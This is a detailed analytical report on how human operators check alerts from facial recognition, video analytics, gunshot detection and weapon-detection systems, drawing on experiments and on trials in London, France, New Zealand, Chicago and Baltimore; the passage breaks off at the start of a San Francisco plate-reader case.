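Tightening the threshold cuts the number of false matches a hundredfold, and the operators' poorer performance offsets only a small part of that reduction. Operators help at either setting, though less at the strict one. They also reject many genuine matches, since the volunteers accepted only 67% of them.

Operators probably reject a smaller share of genuine matches in practice than the volunteers did in the experiment. The genuine pairs in the experiment were those the software had rated least alike, and the researchers counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. Volunteers may also have got used to answering "different", because three-quarters of the pairs showed different people.

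Police systems work at much stricter settings than any in the experiment. With a watchlist of about 18,000 faces, as in Croydon, a threshold that allowed one false match in 100,000 comparisons would wrongly flag about one passer-by in six. The Metropolitan Police get roughly one false alert per 300,000 faces scanned. Edakoth and colleagues expect people to do even worse on the false matches that get through these stricter settings. But their photographs were all sharp and well lit, and some false matches on blurred street images might be easier to notice.

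The share of false matches that volunteers accepted also depended on the software. At the strictest setting, it varied nearly twofold between the four algorithms, though they were about equally accurate. A police force that compares products only by accuracy could buy one whose mistakes its officers are unusually bad at catching.

### How the software's answer changes the judgement

The volunteers in that experiment did not know the software's result, but a police operator always knows that it has found a match, because that is what an alert means. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, measured how much knowing a result affects people's judgements. They recruited 376 volunteers in Maryland and analysed the answers of 343, who each rated 12 difficult pairs of faces on paper. Some saw only the faces, while others also saw a label, "same person"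 or "different people", supposedly from a computer or another human. Half of the labels were wrong.

| What the label said | Different people judged the same | Same person judged the same |
|---|---|---|
| No label | 19% | 70% |
| "Different people" | 17% | 66% |
| "Same person" | 25% | 72% |

The labels changed how much resemblance the volunteers required before calling two faces the same, but did not measurably affect how well they could tell faces apart. It made no difference whether volunteers were told the label came from a person or a computer, although more people said they distrusted other humans' ability to identify faces than said they distrusted a computer's. The Dutch experiments on algorithmic advice similarly found that people follow a machine about as readily as a person.

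In a live system, operators only see the label "same person", so any bias from it pushes them towards accepting the match. The 21% figure is therefore probably an underestimate for a control room, unless training offsets that bias. The bias also seems to be stronger when the faces are harder to see. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces were masked.

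Labels that are wrong half the time poorly represent modern software, and later experiments used much more accurate systems. Carragher and Hancock had people judge 84 pairs of faces alone and then another 84 with a simulated system's answer on the screen. The researchers based its answers on a real algorithm but added a few mistakes to see whether anyone would correct them. *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) used a similar system but removed the faces from the screen after two, five or ten seconds.

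| Experiment | People using the software | Correct alone | Correct with software | Software alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carragher and Hancock, answer only | 53 | 75% | 83% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and Hancock, answer and similarity score | 48 | 76% | 87% | 97.6% |
| Carragher and colleagues | 160 | 82% | 91% | 95% |
| Hua and colleagues | 129 | 65% | 79% | 92.3% |

In each experiment, people judged more accurately with the software than without it, but less accurately than the software alone. They overruled many of its correct answers and accepted many of its mistakes. Showing them the similarity score or telling them how accurate the system was made no significant difference. In one of Carragher and Hancock's experiments, the system erred only on pairs that people working alone had found easy, and participants still often failed to correct it.

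The participants in the 2024 experiment seem to have expected this. They knew that the system was right 95% of the time, yet on average they predicted that they would score 81.5% with its help. Only 12 of the 160 expected to beat it. People who trusted the system gained more from using it, as one would expect when the system is better than they are. This is a reason to trust accurate software, but it doesn't justify having somebody check it.

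Hua and colleagues tested the effect of time pressure, which is still unsettled. The software helped most when people had seen the faces for only two seconds. People also changed their answers more often then, perhaps only because their first answers were worse and so disagreed with the software more often. When the software was wrong, people's accuracy fell by 31% to 45% from its initial level, but the differences between the time limits were not statistically significant. The software gave only two wrong answers per time limit, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. Confidence made a clearer difference. Participants who had been guessing switched to the software's wrong answer 33% of the time, compared with 7% for those who had felt certain.

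The "software alone" score is a harsh standard for a police operator, however. The scores in the table include pairs that the software classified as different, which a live system would never show the operator. Half of the pairs were genuine matches, whereas the proportion among police alerts can take almost any value. An operator who scores lower than the software overall may still be useful if the few mistakes they catch would each have meant stopping an innocent person. The more important test is how people respond when the software wrongly labels a pair "same". In Carragher and Hancock's first experiment, the software made this error on only two pairs. Accuracy on those pairs fell by about 15 percentage points when people saw the wrong answer, compared with 3 points in a group without the software.

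### What operators did in the London trials

The best independent study of British police operators using live facial recognition is now several years old. The Metropolitan Police ran ten trial deployments of the technology between 2016 and 2019. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) describes the last six, which researchers watched from the control rooms and alongside officers in the street.

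The system produced 42 alerts that the researchers could analyse. Operators rejected 16 as not credible and sent officers after the people flagged in the other 26. Four disappeared into the crowd. Officers stopped the remaining 22, checked their identities and found that the system had matched eight correctly and 14 incorrectly.

Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, reported that the system was 81% inaccurate, a figure that became well known, and that the force had attacked the findings. The 81% is an upper limit because it counts every alert not proved right as wrong, including those for four people who got away and 16 whom nobody stopped. Of the 42 alerts, 14 (33%) were proved false, so the true figure lies somewhere between 33% and 81%.

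The same uncertainty affects any estimate of how much the operators helped. If all 16 rejections were right, then, leaving out the four people who got away, the software raised 30 false alerts and the operators accepted 14 of them, or 47%. Their checking would have raised precision from 21% to 36%. If some rejections were wrong, the operators let wanted people walk past, and precision improved by less.

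Even on the favourable assumption, officers accepted false matches at more than twice the rate of Edakoth's untrained volunteers on the hardest pairs. Poorer images may explain part of the gap. Another likely cause is what Fussey and Murray call a "presumption to intervene", a tendency to stop the person unless there was a clear reason not to. They also found that officers judged alerts inconsistently. Operators who were unsure could send an officer to find out, whereas volunteers' unsure answers in effect counted as rejections.

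Stopping people to check a match can be a reasonable way to catch wanted people, since a stop can confirm someone's identity when comparing two photographs can't. But the real check then happens on the street instead of in the control room, and innocent people have to take part in it. In these trials, nearly two out of three people whom officers stopped were the wrong person, even though a human had looked at the match and approved it.

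Correct matches also caused problems. The police had to assemble the watchlist by hand from several databases, and some of it was out of date. The system sometimes flagged people for a serious offence that the courts had already dealt with, and officers then arrested them for a lesser offence that probably would not have put them on the list. An operator cannot detect this by comparing the two faces, because they match.

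### Where the improvement came from

The Metropolitan Police now report that ten of their 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were false, a rate of 0.5%. The rate in the trials was at least 33%. The Metropolitan Police's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports more than 1,400 arrests by October 2025, with more than 1,000 people charged or cautioned. When the force won its court case in 2026, it put the total at more than 2,100 arrests. The lamppost cameras in Croydon accounted for 173 of them in six months, according to UKPOL's *Met Police Says Facial Recognition Pilot Helped Arrest Wanted Offenders*.

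Operators can have contributed very little to the fall in false alerts, because the force counts alerts when the software raises them, before anyone accepts or rejects them. Even if operators had approved every alert in 2024–25, 99.5% of their approvals would have been right. However, the force has recorded some unconfirmed alerts as true, so its officers' judgement does affect the count.

The improvement therefore came from the software, the threshold and the watchlist. Their contributions are hard to separate, partly because better software allows a stricter threshold without missing too many genuine matches. Edakoth and colleagues write that government users have typically wanted systems to miss fewer than 5% of genuine matches while falsely matching no more than 0.1% of other pairs. Modern systems can miss fewer than 1% while falsely matching under 0.0001%, a thousand times lower. Some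 of the gain may also come from where the police put the cameras and whom they look for, as the contrast between Croydon and the railway stations suggests.

With so few false alerts, a cautious operator can do more harm than good. If operators had judged the 2,077 alerts only as accurately as Edakoth's volunteers judged the hardest pairs, they would have stopped about eight of the ten false alerts but also rejected nearly 700 correct ones. Trained officers looking at clearer matches should do much better, but an operator who wrongly rejected just one correct alert in a hundred would still lose about 20, twice the total number of false alerts.

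In a more extreme case, Sussex Police scanned 180,000 faces and received 61 alerts, all of them correct, according to Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*. Sixty-one alerts are too few to rule out that a few per cent of the system's alerts are false. They also don't show how well the Sussex operators reject false matches, because there were none to reject.

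The case for keeping a human check rests on those few errors, which do not seem to be spread evenly across ethnic groups. Eight of the Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in 2024–25 involved people from black ethnic backgrounds, BBC News reported. None of the ten led to an arrest. The force said the sample was very small and that any demographic imbalances were not statistically significant.

Even a sample of ten can be informative. If half of the people who walked past the cameras were black, eight or more of the ten false alerts would involve black people by chance about one time in 18. If a quarter were black, that would happen about one time in 2,400. So whether the force's reassurance is justified depends heavily on the racial makeup of the crowd.

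A racial imbalance in false alerts could come from the watchlist even if the software recognised all faces equally well. A false alert needs somebody on the list who resembles the passer-by, so a list with a high proportion of black people would produce more false alerts about black passers-by. That would be no better for the person wrongly stopped, but the police would have to change the watchlist or raise the threshold, because buying better-balanced software would not be enough.

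### Two checkers in New Zealand supermarkets

A shop has less reason than a police force to stop people on a possible match, and it can require more people to agree before it acts. Foodstuffs North Island, a New Zealand supermarket company, tried live facial recognition in 25 of its shops between February and September 2024 to detect people on a watchlist. According to RNZ (2025), two trained staff had to verify each match. EU law has a similar two-person rule for some biometric systems.

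Requiring two people to agree on a match reduces false matches, but it also misses more genuine ones. If they judged independently, with the error rates of Edakoth's volunteers on the hardest pairs, both would accept a false match only 4% of the time, compared with 21% for one person. Both would accept a genuine match only 45% of the time, compared with 67% for one person. That trade-off may suit a supermarket, since wrongly accusing a customer of being a known offender is worse than letting an offender in.

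Two people rarely judge independently, though, because they are looking at the same two faces, and a lookalike who fools one of them will often fool the other. The second person may also be swayed by knowing what the first decided. Howard and colleagues found that a "same person" label from a human swayed people just as much as one from a computer. The second check is most useful when the second checker doesn't know the first one's answer.

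New Zealand's Privacy Commissioner, Michael Webster, ran an inquiry alongside the trial and found that it complied with the country's Privacy Act. In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, Webster called the technology "effective at reducing harmful behaviour", especially serious violence. This is evidence about the cameras and staff together, and a shop could become safer even if its staff sometimes confronted the wrong customer. Mary Sagen, writing for a civil liberties group, instead emphasised the accuracy problems described in the inquiry's report. Her article, *Serious accuracy issues identified in Foodstuffs facial recognition trial*, argued that people should consider these problems before more shops adopted the technology.

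The number of faces scanned does little to settle this. Biometric Update's *New Zealand’s privacy watchdog okays Foodstuffs facial recognition trial* puts it at more than 225.9 million, which works out at about 40,000 a day in each shop. New Zealand has only about five million people, so the system must have counted the same shoppers many times. Dividing any number of mistakes by 225.9 million would produce a tiny error rate, but that rate would be a poor measure of the risk to a regular customer, who passes the camera every week.

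The Commissioner was also concerned about which customers would bear that risk. B2B News' *Foodstuffs’ live facial recognition trial successful but with privacy concerns* (2025) reported that the software came from overseas and nobody had tested it on New Zealand's population, so it was uncertain whether it would make more mistakes with Māori and Pacific shoppers. Two members of staff can reject a bad match, but they cannot tell from a single pair of faces that the software keeps flagging the same group of people by mistake. To find that out, somebody has to record and count both the rejected and the accepted alerts.

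## Deciding whether to send someone

An operator can accept an alert as correct and still have no good reason to send anyone. While responders deal with one alert, other calls have to wait. In the French trial of video analytics around the 2024 Olympics, operators accepted thousands of alerts as correct but sent someone to only a handful.

### When a response is worth its cost

Sending someone makes sense when

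chance that the alert is right × harm that a response would avert > cost of responding

The chance that the alert is right is the precision of similar alerts after an operator has checked them. A response usually averts less harm than the event could cause, because the team may arrive too late or someone on the spot may already be dealing with it. For example, a person on a railway line is in mortal danger, but a guard ten minutes away can do little to help.

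Sending a team takes up its time, may cause disruption, such as stopped trains, and can harm an innocent person if the alert is wrong. It can also harm other people whose calls are left waiting.

Sending someone is worthwhile when the chance that the alert is right exceeds the cost of the response divided by the harm it would avert. If a response would avert harm worth 20 times its cost, the control room should send someone whenever that chance is above 5%. If the harm is worth only twice the cost, the chance must exceed 50%. A control room can therefore reasonably ignore a bin bag that has a 40% chance of being suspicious, yet send a team at once when there is a 10% chance that someone is on the tracks.

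Sending patrols to check alerts makes other callers wait longer, and the wait rises steeply as patrols get busier. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, one patrol deals with jobs that arrive at random and vary randomly in length. If the patrol is busy for a share *u* of its time, the average wait is *u* ÷ (1 − *u*) times the length of an average job. If jobs last half an hour on average, alerts that raise the patrol's busy time from 80% to 90% lengthen the average wait from two hours to four and a half. Real police forces have many patrols and deal with urgent calls first, so their waits are much shorter, but they also rise faster and faster as spare capacity runs out.

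### How many alerts an operator can check

Checking has a cost as well, and a short sum gives the number of operators it will occupy:

operators needed = alerts per hour × minutes per check ÷ 60

Cannes had too few officers checking alarms during its film festival in May 2024. According to the Comité d'évaluation, the software raised 37,194 alarms over the festival's 13 days. Municipal police officers watched for them around the clock, one per shift. If the software ran the whole time, it raised about 119 alarms an hour, or one every 30 seconds. At one minute per check, that would keep two officers busy without a break.

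The officers dealt with 25,639 of the alarms, which gave them at most 44 seconds for each. Nobody dealt with the other 11,555, or 31% of the total. Officers called the system unsustainable and even discouraging.

The railway SNCF, by contrast, received 1,552 alerts over 56 days, about 28 a day. Even if each had taken five minutes to check, they would have filled only about seven minutes of every hour that its video operators were on duty. SNCF added no operators to deal with the alerts.

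The sum is a minimum, since an operator may also have to wait for the next alert. Paris police had to assign someone to the alerts full time, and that person had to watch the screen because the software made no sound when it raised one. In Cannes, the officer watching the screen could otherwise have been on the street during the town's busiest fortnight, and the town concluded after the festival that it could have used its staff better.

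### From alert to intervention in the French trial

French law allowed the trial to run until 31 March 2025, and the published results cover April to December 2024. In that time, four organisations used the software at 33 events, in about 70 places and on about 800 cameras. The Comité d’évaluation collected figures from all four, but they did not all count the same things.

| Organisation and period | Alerts | What happened next | Field interventions |
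|---|---|---|---|
| RATP, Olympics | 2,085 | 14 passed to the security control room | A few in the whole trial |
| SNCF, Olympics | 989 | 21 of the 270 abandoned-object alerts judged relevant | 3 |
| Cannes, film festival | 37,194 | 25,639 dealt with on screen | 0 |
| Paris police, Paralympics | 431 | 55 judged useful | 1 in the whole trial |

The metro operator RATP counted 1,569 of its alerts during the Olympics as correct and 516 as false. Its operators passed 14 to the security control room, less than 1% of the correct ones. During the Paralympics they passed on 7 out of 472.

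The type of alert that was right most often was not the type most likely to matter:

| RATP, Olympics | Correct | False | Relevant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a forbidden area | 1,222 | 324 | 11 |
| Abandoned object | 42 | 151 | 2 |
| Crowd density | 305 | 41 | 1 |

Crowd density alerts were correct 88% of the time, but only one in 346 mattered. Abandoned-object alerts were correct 22% of the time, yet about one in 97 mattered. Two relevant objects are too few to establish a rate, but the results suggest that precision alone is a poor basis for ranking alerts.

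RATP and the committee also disagree about what counts as an intervention. Over the whole trial, the operators passed 62 cases to the control room. RATP calls all of them operational interventions based directly on an alert, while the committee calls them requests for a further check, a few of which led to someone being sent. If RATP counted them all in the same way, only 21 of the 62 came from the Olympics and Paralympics, and the other 41 came from much shorter deployments for concerts and other events, when fewer police were around to notice trouble themselves.

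SNCF sent someone seven times during the trial, six times for people in forbidden areas and once for an abandoned object. In one case, the software detected a person on the Eurostar tracks at the Gare du Nord. The person was behaving dangerously and had gone under the front of a train. The operator alerted the station's security staff, and national police caught the person further along. For the abandoned object, also at the Gare du Nord, staff set up a security cordon and brought in a dog team.

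Cannes sent nobody to respond to alerts during its film festival. The people the software detected in forbidden areas were all security guards at the festival venue. The town then switched to better-placed cameras, raised the alert thresholds and used the software at three more events. At the Christmas market, a weapon alert sent municipal police to the funfair, where they found a blunt katana won at a stall. The alert was arguably correct, and sending officers was reasonable because a sword in a crowd could do great harm and the police were close by.

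### How Paris police counted 55 actions and the committee one intervention

Paris police kept no statistics during the Olympics because, they said, officers had not yet used the AI enough. For the Paralympics they reported 431 alerts, 45 of them false. They said 55 were of operational interest and allowed the command room to act, but the Comité d’évaluation attributes only one field intervention to the alerts.

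The two figures measure different things. The police counted alerts that led the command room to act, which could presumably be as little as asking officers at a gate to keep people moving. The committee looked for dangerous situations that required an intervention and nobody would have detected without the software.

Most of the police alerts, 401 of 431, were also about crowd density, which seldom calls for a patrol. At least 28 of the 55 useful alerts must have been about density, because only 27 of the correct alerts were about anything else. The committee found that no density alert had required an intervention.

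The single intervention also doesn't seem to be one of the 55. It followed an intrusion at Vaires-sur-Marne, the rowing and canoeing venue, and the police list of 431 alerts has no category for intrusions. So it would be wrong to conclude that the police acted on 55 alerts and only one of those actions was worthwhile.

### Why most correct alerts led to no response

The most common explanation for not sending anyone after a correct alert is that officers were already there. Paris had an exceptional number of police, gendarmes and volunteers on duty during the Games, and RATP says this is why it passed on so few correct alerts. At the Yves-du-Manoir stadium on 29 July, police had pointed an AI-equipped camera at a side entrance that officers were already guarding, so sending another team would have prevented almost no harm, even if the alert was accurate.

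A shortage of staff can also make an alert useless. SNCF chose not to use the software in stations where nobody could respond quickly, because a person can cross the tracks and be gone before a guard arrives from several minutes away. It also left out the stations with the most guards and police, including those near the Stade de France, the main Olympic stadium. That left stations such as Saint-Quentin-en-Yvelines, which had enough staff to respond but not enough to watch every area.

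The software also suited Vaires-sur-Marne, where police used it to watch a large area that was closed to the public and had no permanent patrols, but that officers on bicycles could reach fairly quickly. Branches, animals and insects triggered many false alarms there. Police used drones to check alerts sooner, which reduced the effort spent on false ones.

In other cases, operators decided by looking at the video. RATP's operators looked at the scene from neighbouring cameras and called the control room if they were still in doubt. SNCF's operators could open any of 11,000 cameras in stations around Paris, although the software analysed no more than about 300 at a time.

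For some events, operators had already made the decision when they chose the system's settings. RATP set the speed threshold for a "crowd movement" so high that it received no such alerts during the Olympics, which meant the decision was not left to anyone who could see the crowd.

### Whether few interventions make the software useless

The Comité d'évaluation called the number of interventions extremely low for the technology and money involved. But it described the software's operational value as "limited but real" and argued that this value could not be judged by the number of interventions alone. Before anyone is sent, an alert can prompt a check that helps prevent an incident. The alerts also helped some operators concentrate on potentially dangerous situations and distribute staff better.

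The organisations that used the software made a similar case. RATP said it had learned of many intrusions onto the tracks that it would normally have missed, and had changed its security arrangements to discourage them. It also halved its response time to alerts. SNCF argued that it would have sent staff far more often in a normal period, with fewer police in its stations. Île-de-France Mobilités, the region's transport authority, pointed out that ordinary cameras only help operators check alarms that come from another source.

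In *Rapport d'information*, a report for the French Senate, Dumont and de La Gontrie (2025) accepted part of this argument. They agreed that interventions could not be the only measure of effectiveness, since an alert is meant to help an operator decide, and the right decision may be to do nothing. They found the results too limited and patchy to justify either keeping the software permanently or abandoning it, and recommended a longer trial.

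Abandoned luggage is the best argument for counting more than interventions. SNCF has to cordon off an average of 14,000 objects a year. When staff find an abandoned object, they have 20 minutes to investigate, including looking for the owner. If staff get an alert about a suitcase while its owner is still in the station, they may avoid both the cordon and the train delays. The records would then show this success as an on-screen check with no intervention.

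But that benefit remains mostly hypothetical. A check is only useful if it reveals something that matters or saves somebody a journey, and an operator who clears a false alarm from the software is only dealing with extra work that the software created. Few of the abandoned-object alerts at SNCF or RATP were relevant, and neither organisation reported how many cordons it had avoided. That would have been a better measure than the number of alerts or interventions.

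The cost per intervention doesn't show whether the alerts were worth the money either. SNCF's share of the contract came to about €238,000, or €34,000 for each of its seven interventions, before counting staff time. That would be cheap if the operator at the Gare du Nord saved a life or prevented an accident that would have stopped the Eurostar for hours during the Olympics, but a waste if a guard on the platform would have seen the same person a moment later. To find out, SNCF would have had to compare similar stations with and without the software, rather than choosing the stations where it expected the alerts to help.

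The users still wanted to continue, and the regional transport authority and all four organisations spoke in favour of the technology. Some of the people watching the screens were less enthusiastic. One Paris police operator told the committee during the Olympics that the technology was "perhaps the future, not the present".

### The extension to 2030

In April 2025 the Constitutional Council, which reviews French laws, struck out Parliament's first attempt to extend the trial, which legislators had added to a bill on transport security. The Council ruled that the extension had no link to the original bill, according to a submission by the digital rights group La Quadrature du Net (2025). The Council did not rule on the software itself. Parliament later passed an extension to 2027 in connection with the 2030 Winter Olympics, which France will host.

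The Assemblée nationale's law committee heard that every review of the first trial had found the preparation period too short, especially for the video software. Later results from Cannes suggest that the people using the software learned with practice, although the software itself could not. That is a fair reason for a longer trial, but it applies to almost any new tool that disappoints at first.

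In 2026 the government included another extension of the trial in a broad public order bill known as Ripost. When legislators removed the article, the government proposed an amendment in the Assemblée nationale to restore it and let the trial run until 31 December 2030. Socialist members proposed an amendment to keep the end date at 2027, arguing that the results of the trial were already known. In the final debate, the interior minister, Laurent Nuñez, called the software indispensable and said that the trial should be longer and wider (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu intégral*, 2026).

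The National Assembly adopted the final text, *Projet de loi visant à offrir des réponses immédiates* (2026), on 21 July. The Constitutional Council upheld most of the law on 14 August, according to RTL's *Une "intransigeance avec la délinquance"* (2026). Article 50 extends the trial to 2030, as La Quadrature du Net's *Loi RIPOST adoptée* (2026) explains.

The same article lets the authorities use the software around buildings and public places that are particularly exposed to terrorism or serious violence, even without an event. They can authorise it for up to three months at a time and renew the authorisation for as long as the threat lasts. Under the original law, each authorisation lasted up to a month and had to be for a sporting, recreational or cultural event. La Quadrature du Net, which opposes the technology, expects the new rules to make surveillance almost permanent in some places.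 A ministerial order will list the places, but the list was still unknown in September 2026.

Paris police had wanted more freedom to respond to incidents. During the Olympics, a stone marten, a relative of the weasel, damaged fibre-optic cables near the Château de Vincennes on three successive nights. Before they knew the cause, police considered using the software to detect whoever was approaching the cables, but the law did not clearly allow it and the paperwork would have taken too long. Officers identified the animal by watching the video themselves.

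The wider trial could test SNCF's claim that the alerts would be more useful in normal times. With fewer police around, more events will go unnoticed until the software detects them, but there will also be fewer people to send. A useful evaluation would have to record whether each alert was correct, how long a team took to arrive and what it found. La Quadrature du Net asks whether the evaluation committee, which criticised the software's effectiveness, will continue its work.

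### A patrol for every gunshot alert

French operators decided case by case, but a police force can also set a general policy. When ShotSpotter, the best-known gunshot detection system, detects a bang, the company's staff listen to the recording before passing an alert to the police. Many American forces have sent a patrol to every one of these alerts. The reasoning is that a shooting may have left someone wounded, so even a small chance of finding a victim can justify sending a patrol.

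Auditors in two cities found that patrols sent to gunshot alerts usually discovered no evidence of a shooting. Chicago's Office of Inspector General examined 50,176 alerts from January 2020 to May 2021 for *The Chicago Police Department's Use of ShotSpotter Technology* (2021). Officers recorded evidence of a gun crime in 4,556 cases, or 9%. The New York City Comptroller's 2024 audit of the city's police covered 940 alerts from June 2023. Officers confirmed 122 as shootings (13%), judged 47 unfounded and could not confirm the other 771. Even if only one officer went to each alert, the unconfirmed and unfounded ones took up more than 400 hours, or about half an hour each.

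SoundThinking, the company that makes ShotSpotter, replies that an unconfirmed alert is not necessarily false. Somebody may have picked up the cartridge cases, the shooter may have used a revolver, which doesn't eject them, or witnesses may not want to talk. The company says its system is 97% accurate. It also argues that people report only a minority of gunfire to the police, so the alerts can lead officers to victims nobody has called about.

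The objection to treating unconfirmed alerts as false is sound. The company's 97% figure has the opposite weakness, because it depends largely on police forces reporting errors, and an officer who finds an empty street often can't tell whether the alert was wrong. The true precision probably lies between the auditors' figures and the company's.

The dispatch rule also depends on how much harm the patrol averts, so even perfect precision would not justify the policy by itself. Officers who reach an empty street avert little harm, even if someone did fire a gun there five minutes earlier. The case for sending them depends on the few alerts that lead to a victim, a suspect or useful evidence.

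Sending officers to gunshot alerts can delay help for people who call about something else. *The Unintended Consequences of Policing Technology*, by the economists Michael Topper and Toshio Ferrazares, compares Chicago police districts that adopted ShotSpotter at different times. After a district adopted it, police took about a minute longer to send officers to the most urgent emergency calls, and officers arrived nearly two minutes later. They also became less likely to make an arrest, probably because they were busy looking into gunshot alerts. A force that counts only the victims it finds through the alerts will miss these effects, which are spread thinly over thousands of other calls.

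### Confirming burglar alarms before sending police

Police have dealt with unreliable alerts from burglar alarms for decades. Rana Sampson's *False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for American police forces, reports that 94% to 98% of alarm calls are false. Some forces therefore attend only after the owner, a private guard or a camera has confirmed signs of a break-in, a policy called verified response. They generally still go straight to panic and robbery alarms, which a person sets off on purpose.

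Suppose 100 alarms ring, four of them for real burglaries, and each police visit takes 20 minutes. Police would spend 33 hours attending them all, or more than eight hours for each real burglary. If guards check first and pass on the four burglaries along with four false alarms, the police spend less than three hours. Salt Lake City adopted this approach, called verified response, in 2000, and the number of alarms its police attended fell by about 90%.

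Much of what the police save becomes a cost to building owners or alarm companies, who have to pay guards to visit the buildings instead. That may be fair, because they are the ones who can repair a faulty sensor, and they have little reason to do so while the police respond for free. The main disadvantage is that officers reach real burglaries later and catch fewer burglars in the act.

Waiting for confirmation before sending someone makes more sense for burglar alarms than for gunshot alerts. Most burglar alarms protect property, and a few more minutes seldom change the loss much, but a gunshot victim may die while a guard confirms the shooting. Cameras can ease this trade-off if they let an operator check within seconds. The French operators were in effect using verified response, confirming alerts on their own screens.

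### Patrols reserved for camera operators

In Newark, New Jersey, a camera operator who saw a drug deal or a fight about to start reported it to the police dispatcher, and the report joined the same queue as emergency calls from the public. By the time a car was free, it was often too late for officers to act.

Eric Piza and colleagues tested a remedy in *The effects of merging proactive CCTV monitoring with directed police patrol* (2015). They randomly divided 38 areas covered by cameras into two groups. The first kept its usual arrangements. The second got an extra camera operator and two patrol cars that responded only to what that operator saw, without going through the normal queue. Violent crime and social disorder fell significantly in the second group compared with the first, but drug crime did not clearly change.

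Because the researchers assigned the areas at random, this trial is much stronger evidence than the French figures that monitoring camera feeds can reduce crime when somebody is ready to respond. But it changed both the monitoring and the response, so it can't show how much each contributed. The police cars may also have deterred people by being nearby. The operator looked for trouble without software alerts, so the trial does not show that an automated system would work as well.

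Reserved patrols also depend on someone filtering the alerts first. RATP's software raised about 104 alerts a day during the Olympics. If each visit took half an hour, responding to all of them would have kept more than two patrols busy around the clock. RATP's operators passed on 14 alerts in 20 days, which would have taken one patrol seven hours in total.

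## What officers do when an alert sends them

Officers who respond to an alert usually know less about it than the operator who passed it on. A score, such as a 90% likelihood that an object is a gun, appears on the operator's screen as a "hit". A dispatcher then radios officers about a stolen car or a person with a weapon, and they look for a suspect. Reasons for doubt tend to get lost in this process, so the officers may never hear that the picture was blurred, that nobody had read the number plate, or that somebody had already cancelled the alert.

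This affects what they do when they arrive. Officers who expect an armed person may point their guns first and ask questions afterwards.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On 20 October 2025, police held four teenagers at gunpoint outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. The school's cameras fed weapon-detection software made by Omnilert, and the software had mistaken a bag of crisps in 16-year-old Taki Allen's hand for a gun.

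The times below come from Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025). The role of Omnilert's own staff comes from Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7.04 pm | Omnilert, whose monitoring staff had reviewed the image, sent out the alert |
| 7.05–7.06 pm | Two school safety officials and a police liaison reviewed the alert and cancelled it |
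| 7.17 pm | The principal reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school, who called the local precinct |
| 7.23 pm | The first officer arrived |

Five people in the school system and ten in the police received the alert, according to a state inspector general's report covered by The Banner, a local news outlet. The district sends alerts to principals only to keep them informed, so the principal had no part in deciding whether this one was real. But she had the picture on her phone and did not know that the safety office had dealt with the alert.

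The principal had opened a link in a text message, watched the video and paused it to enlarge the image. The cancellation came in another text, which the inspector general said someone zooming in on a phone could miss. The principal told investigators that she noticed it only after she had tried to contact safety staff and police had told her the school grounds were clear.

The officers in the patrol cars had not seen the cancellation either, even though a police liaison had helped make it. Police later said they had responded to "a report of a suspicious person with a weapon", ABC 17 News reported, a description that omitted the automated system and the three people who had found no gun.

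*School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) describes the encounter as the students' lawsuit presents it. At least six police cars pulled up, and eight officers, several with guns drawn, ran towards the four boys. They handcuffed and searched them all and found no weapon. One officer then said, "It's the Omnilert."

Three reviewers had already looked at the image and reached the right conclusion, but the officers seem to have received the image without that conclusion. The lawsuit alleges that the principal sent a screenshot to the school's police officer, who forwarded it to colleagues, according to Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026). Police also showed Allen the image, and he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

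### What the reviews found

The school district and the police reviewed the case within about a week and treated it mainly as a failure to follow existing procedures. They promised to remind principals to contact the safety office directly and to remind school police officers what to do after hours.

The inspector general's report, published in November 2025, found that cancelled alerts could reach the police as active threats and that the messages made the cancellation easy to miss. The district said it had trained principals in person, but it had no attendance records to prove this. The inspector general recommended holding training twice a year, reviewing how many people receive alerts, and replacing text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone would see an alert in the same format. The district accepted the recommendations.

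Training may help, but a dispatcher could also ask the safety office whether an alert is still active, which would work even if a principal had forgotten the training. Six minutes passed between the principal's call and the first officer's arrival, which was enough time to ask and to warn the officers on their way.

The inspector general also found that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, with an object extending slightly beyond his fingers, rather than simply mistaking a crisp packet for a gun. According to the report, the software showed no bias because it does not consider race or gender. But software that ignores race can still make more mistakes about some groups, and only a comparison of error rates would show whether this software does. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have called the police about white boys, a question that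 examining the software cannot answer.

Omnilert's monitoring staff filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts they forwarded to the schools over two years, fewer than 1% required a call to the police. Fewer than one in 2,500 of the original detections therefore needed a police response. The lawsuit describes more than 99% of the alerts as false, but Matthews points out that some showed replica weapons or objects worth checking. Those alerts may have been correct, or at least reasonable, even if they didn't require armed officers.

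The software gave the object in Allen's hand a 90% probability of being a gun, according to the lawsuit. Such a score describes how strongly an image resembles what the software has learned to detect, and it can be far higher than the share of alerts that turn out to matter. An officer who heard the number might reasonably think that nine out of ten such alerts were real, but the district's record was a much better guide to whether anyone needed the police.

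Omnilert said the process had worked as intended. This is partly true, because people checked the alert and cancelled it within two minutes. The students sued the company, the county, the school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. They want damages and a court order stopping the county and its schools from using such systems until they have adequate procedures for checking alerts and communicating cancellations, according to *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee, which represents the students. No court has yet ruled on their claims.

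### A misread plate in San Francisco

Police made a similar mistake with a plate reader in San Francisco on the night of 30 March 2009. A camera on a police car misread the plate of Denise Green's burgundy Lexus, 5SOW350, as 5SOW750, the plate of a wanted vehicle (Judge Sessions, *Green v. City and County of San Francisco*, 2014).

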